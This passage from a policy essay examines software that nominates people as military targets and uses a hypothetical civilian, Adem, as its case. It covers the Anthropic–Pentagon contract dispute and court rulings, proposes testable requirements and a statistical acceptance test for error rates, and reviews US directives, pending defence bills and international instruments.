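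A supplier has more influence through training, which shapes what a model will refuse. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing authorised national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). But in the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The worry therefore supports testing every supplier's models and only weakly supports singling out one.

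Neither of Anthropic's limits would have protected Adem. He isn't American, and an officer would formally approve the strike, so the weapon would not be autonomous. Claude could have searched his calls, summarised his file and drafted the case against him within both limits. The two sides were arguing about extreme uses of military AI, but much of the harm described in earlier sections arises when software suggests a target and a person approves it.

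The phrase "any lawful use" limits the customer to lawful uses but lets the customer decide what is lawful. If the Pentagon's lawyers adopt the broad membership test, nominating an armed group's cook counts as a lawful use under the contract, even if the supplier or the ICRC disagrees.

Courts have reached opposite results under two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She noted that the department had kept negotiating after the measures and had written "we are very close here", which did not suggest that it really feared sabotage. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* records that she set the designation aside and that the government's appeal against her earlier injunction was still open in October.

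The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Huamani reports that the decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring Anthropic's products from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

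The Pentagon made agreements with other AI companies without waiting for the courts to rule. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reports that by 1 May SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle had agreed to provide AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". On its face, that wording does not exclude either use that Anthropic refused. Emil Michael, the under secretary, said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Lauren Kahn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, welcomed the agreements, partly because users who can compare several models learn that they don't all work the same way. She added that the department would have to train its staff to guard against automation bias.

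The Pentagon has eight other suppliers, so a limit in one company's contract can't stop it from using AI in a particular way for long. But the limit can force a public argument, as Anthropic's did. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defence bill before Congress in July would have prohibited the government from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. The Pentagon could still have bought from a company that accepted those terms.

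## Requirements and how each could be tested

Developers can't tell what to build, or buyers what to check, from a contract that permits "any lawful use". They need requirements that a system could fail. For example, "Reviewers shall catch at least 90 of every 100 planted errors" is testable, because a unit that catches only 60 has failed. A requirement such as "The system shall support human judgment" can't be tested, because no result would contradict it.

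The nine requirements below are drawn from the failures described so far. No armed force is publicly known to meet all of them. The numbers in them are illustrations, not established standards.

| Requirement | Test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every training label gives a legal ground | Two lawyers separately relabel 200 random examples | Fewer examples to train on |
| The database keeps rejected cases | Rerun old rejections after each update and count repeat nominations | Files stay open on cleared civilians |
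| Each name has a probability and a range | Check that about 80% of people rated at 80% are members | Many verified cases |
| The program can decline to answer | Remove the deciding records from files and count the names it still puts forward | Missed fighters |
| The file shows evidence for and against, with sources and dates | Plant outdated and exculpatory records and count how many appear | Wider access to secret sources |
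| Only a named authority changes the threshold | Match the logged settings with signed orders | Slower changes during a campaign |
| Independent reviewers judge the evidence before seeing the score | Plant wrong nominations | Analysts' time |
| Investigators audit a random sample of actions | Check whether their findings reach the training list | Staff and access |
| The force suspends the program after a set number of errors | Run a drill with invented audit results | Loss of the tool in mid-campaign |

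### Labels, rejections and doubtful cases

A label such as "operative" should record which legal rule the person meets, the evidence for it and the period it covers, as in "combat role, commands a rocket team, seen in March". An analyst who can't name the rule should not be able to enter the label. In the relabelling test, two lawyers apply the state's written definition to examples without seeing the existing labels. If they reject 30 of 200 examples, about 15% of the training list doesn't belong there (the 95% range is 10% to 20%). If the two lawyers disagree about, say, unarmed members, the state's definition is incomplete.

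Keeping rejected cases poses a privacy risk, because the record that clears Adem still holds information about him that another office could use for something else. The service can limit this risk by keeping only the decision, the reason and the identifiers needed to recognise him. A rejection also should not protect someone forever, because a man cleared last year may since have joined the group. A workable rule is that the program may nominate someone again only on evidence newer than the rejection, and must show the earlier decision when it does.

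Checking the status of 100 people rated at 80% would show the true share of members among people with that rating to within about 8 percentage points. The range around each probability matters too. Two men might both be rated at 60%, one from a thick file of conflicting evidence and the other from six phone calls. The program should report that it doesn't have enough evidence on the second man, and his name should stay off the list.

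Developers can test whether a program nominates people based on their contacts alone by taking 100 files on confirmed fighters and deleting every record of a combat role, leaving only the contacts. If the program still nominates all 100, it is relying on association. A program that passes would also miss real fighters whom the service knows only through their contacts. The presumption of civilian status justifies missing them when the nomination is for an attack, but a service choosing whom to watch could reasonably accept weaker evidence.

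### Evidence, thresholds and stopping

The school in Minab was still listed as a military site seven years after an analyst had written a correction. A file should show when someone first entered each important fact and when someone last confirmed it. Secrecy is an obstacle because a reviewer may not be cleared to know who the informant is. But the file can usually give the type of source and the date without the name, which is enough to show that three reports against Adem all came from the same intercepted call.

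Whoever approves changes to the threshold should also have to approve changes to the definition, because an army can lengthen its list by changing either one. Before signing, that person needs an estimate of the error rate among the people the change would add, not the average for the whole list. To test this, an auditor can pick ten days at random, compare the signed orders with the settings recorded in a log that operators can't edit, and try to change the threshold from an ordinary analyst's account.

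Audits after an action should cover a random sample of strikes, including those nobody has complained about, and the investigators should come from outside the unit that chose the targets. They should establish who the dead were before looking at the original file, for the same reason that reviewers should judge the evidence before seeing the score. Whether the force learns from its audits can be tested by taking 20 people whom investigators found to be civilians and counting how many are still marked as fighters on the training list.

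The force should set the rule for suspending a program in advance, because a commander in the middle of a campaign can always find a reason to wait. Suppose it accepts an error rate of 1%, audits 100 actions at a time and suspends the program at the fourth confirmed error in a batch. A program with a true error rate of 1% would trigger the rule in about 2% of batches, one with a 5% rate in 74%, and one with a 10% rate in 99%. Only errors that the auditors confirm should count, because an enemy could try to stop the program with false reports of civilian deaths.

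### An acceptance test

A buyer first needs to know whether the program is good enough to use. One simple test is to draw 300 nominations at random, have independent investigators establish each person's status, and accept the program only if they find no errors.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random nominations contain no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a rate of 1% and 300 nominations, it is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. If passing the test means having no errors in the sample, a program that is wrong at least 1% of the time would pass no more than about one time in twenty. In this sense, a pass shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. At least 299 nominations are needed for this. The bound is approximately 3/*n*, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 nominations.

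| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 300 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | Practically zero |

A program with an error rate of 0.5% would usually fail this test, even though that is below the 1% bound. A larger sample of 628 nominations could allow up to two errors and still support the 1% bound, and a program with a 0.1% error rate would pass that version 97% of the time. A program with a high error rate would fail quickly. If Lavender was wrong about 10% of the people it marked, as the reported check implies, the test would have had a 96% chance of finding an error in the first 30 names.

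A list of 37,000 people could pass with an error rate of 1%, which means 370 wrong names. The bound also applies only to the list as a whole, and people near the threshold are the most likely to be wrongly listed. A random sample of 300 would include only about 30 people from the lowest-scoring tenth of the list, and finding no errors among them would show only that the error rate in that tenth is below about 10%. Investigators should draw a separate sample of 300 from that part of the list.

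The test is no longer valid once the threshold, the population or the data change, because any of these changes can raise the error rate. Testing each of Unit 8200's roughly 150 reported updates in 2021 on 300 people would have required about 45,000 verified cases, more than the number of people on Lavender's reported list. A force that wants a valid test has to stop updating the program for a while, or at least limit each update to changes it can check separately.

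The force also can't keep testing a program until it passes. A program with an error rate of exactly 1% has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, so the force has to report the failures along with the pass.

### When investigators cannot establish the truth

The 1% bound assumes that the investigators are right. If they miss a third of the errors at random, the bound rises to 1.5%. If they mistake every repairman for a technician, the test can't bound that kind of error.

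War makes it hard to get better evidence about Adem. Investigators can't visit his shop while the armed group controls the town. His neighbours may have fled, or may fear the group or the army questioning them. Asking about him can put him in danger, since the group may conclude that he is an informer. The group hides who its members are, and the intelligence service's other sources may rely on the same phones the program used. His status can also change between the nomination and the inquiry.

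Some cases will therefore remain unresolved. Leaving them out would bias the test, because the people whose status is easy to establish are probably also the easiest for the program to classify. For a list that leads to attacks, the law's treatment of doubt suggests counting every unresolved case as an error. Under that rule, the program would fail with 15 unresolved cases among 300, even if the other 285 were correct, and the force could say only that the error rate was below about 8%.

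As partial substitutes, the force can run the program on old cases that investigators have since settled, or compare an earlier list with membership records captured later. Interviews with detainees can also help, although people who were captured may differ from those who were bombed. These methods can expose a bad program, but they can't show that a new version works in a town where the war has just displaced half the residents.

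A wartime force may therefore be unable to pass the test, however good its software is. This is a reason not to count a nomination as evidence for an attack. The program could still suggest people for analysts to investigate, as long as the case against each person rests on evidence the analysts gathered themselves.

### What existing rules demand

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It already contains several of the ideas above, requiring realistic testing, data sources that personnel can audit, and monitoring for changes in a system's environment, data and use. An autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms or intended targets change substantially, which resembles the rule that an acceptance test lapses. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military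 need.

But the directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", so it appears not to cover a program that only puts names on a list. Maven is arguably part of a weapon system when it sends fire orders to artillery, and the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that suggest possible targets to an operator. If Maven counted as a semi-autonomous weapon, it would have to meet the testing rules but would not need the senior review, because purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt.

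The directive's central aim, preventing "unintended engagements", also fits nomination badly. It defines these as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If an officer reads that Adem is the group's technician and orders a strike that kills him, his death would not be an unintended engagement on a literal reading, because the officer meant to hit him.

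The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published update. The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable and to operate lawfully. It also orders standard test methods within 120 days, but it sets no error rate and lets agencies keep some methods unpublished.

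The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required", so a program told to find everyone on a payroll could meet the definition just by finding them. Another provision bars suppliers from being able to disable a system that forces depend on, so only the government could carry out a rule that required suspending it. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum tells agencies little about how to protect rights and replaces a Biden-era memorandum that emphasised them.

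People disagree about what the revision should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update because nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the term to the software that selects targets and directs weapons. That proposal would still exclude most nomination systems, because it applies only where software can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Lavender, for example, would be excluded because an officer's 20-second check would count as intervention.

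The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The extension also follows the advice of Wood and colleagues, who want rules to name particular kinds of system instead of regulating "AI" in general.

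The Senate committee's version is more detailed than the House committee's and defers less to the Pentagon. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection and to let operators intervene. It would also set testing criteria and create a repository of failures and near misses. If the Pentagon counted a wrong nomination as a near miss when a reviewer caught it, the repository would preserve the rejected cases that developers need. A law that combined the House committee's scope with the Senate committee's record-keeping requirements would be stronger than either version.

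Neither version is law. By mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). A week later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urged legislators to keep robust safeguards in the final text.

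International instruments ask for less, or apply less clearly:

| Instrument | Does it cover nomination software? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Disputed | On parties to the treaty |
| ICRC recommendations | Yes, in general terms | No |
| Political Declaration on military AI | Yes | No |
| UN General Assembly resolutions | Yes, as a subject for discussion | No |

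Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Software that nominates people for attack can reasonably count as part of a method of warfare, though a state could reply that the software harms nobody until an officer acts. Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the treaty, but American policy requires its own legal reviews of weapons. A review before purchase is also limited because an officer could lower the program's threshold for nominating people after lawyers have truthfully concluded that it has lawful uses.

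The ICRC wants human judgment preserved in all decisions on the use of force, including those made with the help of software. Its most specific proposal, made in 2021, is to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. The ban would not cover a program that recommends people as targets to an officer.

The Political Declaration, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, fits nomination systems better. It expressly includes decision-support systems. Its measures include testing systems throughout their lives, training staff against automation bias and being able to switch systems off. But it sets no standard for passing the tests, no one inspects whether states comply, and NSPM-11 doesn't mention it.

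The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI in December 2025 that encourages further discussion, with a three-day meeting planned for June 2026. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) calls a binding framework unlikely in the short term. It adds that armed forces have their own reasons to write rules, because relying too much on software leads them to hit the wrong targets.

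The United States could enact better rules while losing the staff who would check whether anyone followed them. The Senate committee would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that systems work in realistic conditions, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The Pentagon has also cut its teams for reducing civilian harm, which might have run the audits.

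### Whether testing cancels the gain in speed

Critics say such requirements would remove the software's main advantage. NSPM-11 says earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". The Small Wars Journal (2026) reports long-standing friction between the rule on human judgment and the pace of buying weapons. CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already using fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement.

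Many of the requirements add no time to an individual decision. Lawyers can check labels before a campaign, and a program can automatically keep rejected cases and log thresholds. CSIS itself wants forces to analyze missions systematically afterward so that they understand where their systems fail. A force can't learn this from its engagements if it records every dead man as a fighter.

Careful review takes time, but a rough comparison suggests that a force could do it and still keep most of the reduction in staff. At about 1,000 targets a day, the pace at the start of the war with Iran, spending two hours on each would take 200 people working ten-hour shifts. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare 20 staff using Maven with the 2,000 needed in 2003. Adding the reviewers would bring the 20 to 220, about a ninth of the 2003 number. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different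 operations and the reviewers would need skills that are in short supply.

Delay is a more serious objection than cost. Two hours is far too long if a missile launcher is about to fire. But someone who has been on the army's list for weeks, and whom it plans to attack at home, rarely poses such an urgent threat. The full requirements can therefore apply to named individuals, with a shorter procedure for immediate threats and an audit afterwards to catch units that use it for targets that aren't urgent.

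Speed also carries risks for the military's own forces. Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including from targeting recommendations, and questioned whether 90 days left enough time for analysis. He asked for answers by 26 June (Gallego 2026). Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight", but he also worried that officials would be slow to loosen controls as the technology improved. Acceptance tests offer a way to loosen them, since a better program can be approved for wider use when it passes.

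### Whether requirements make the practice look acceptable

Opponents of machine nomination, by contrast, worry that a certificate might reassure officers, politicians and the public about a practice they think should not exist. They add that a force that sets its own test can choose one it expects to pass.

The reported history of Lavender supports this worry, because a sample check there led to less scrutiny of each person on the list. By the officers' account, the check measured affiliation, and the army kept relying on the result while the threshold changed. Those were the faults, rather than sampling itself.

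The requirements guard against this only if failing them has consequences. The force should publish its pass mark before the test, let investigators outside the chain of command establish the facts, and count any test it can't run as a failure. A pass should cover one use in one place for a limited period, and no officer should be able to cite it as evidence about a particular person. Under those conditions, the test is at least as likely to stop a program as to excuse it, and the program described in the Lavender reports would have failed.

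Some people object to scoring a whole population at all, and no acceptance test can resolve that objection. Even a program with no errors would have searched the private lives of everyone in Adem's town, and its list could still lead to strikes that kill too many bystanders. People who want a ban can still support the tests in the meantime, because failures would be evidence for their case, but they have good reason to oppose any law that treats a pass as permission to attack.
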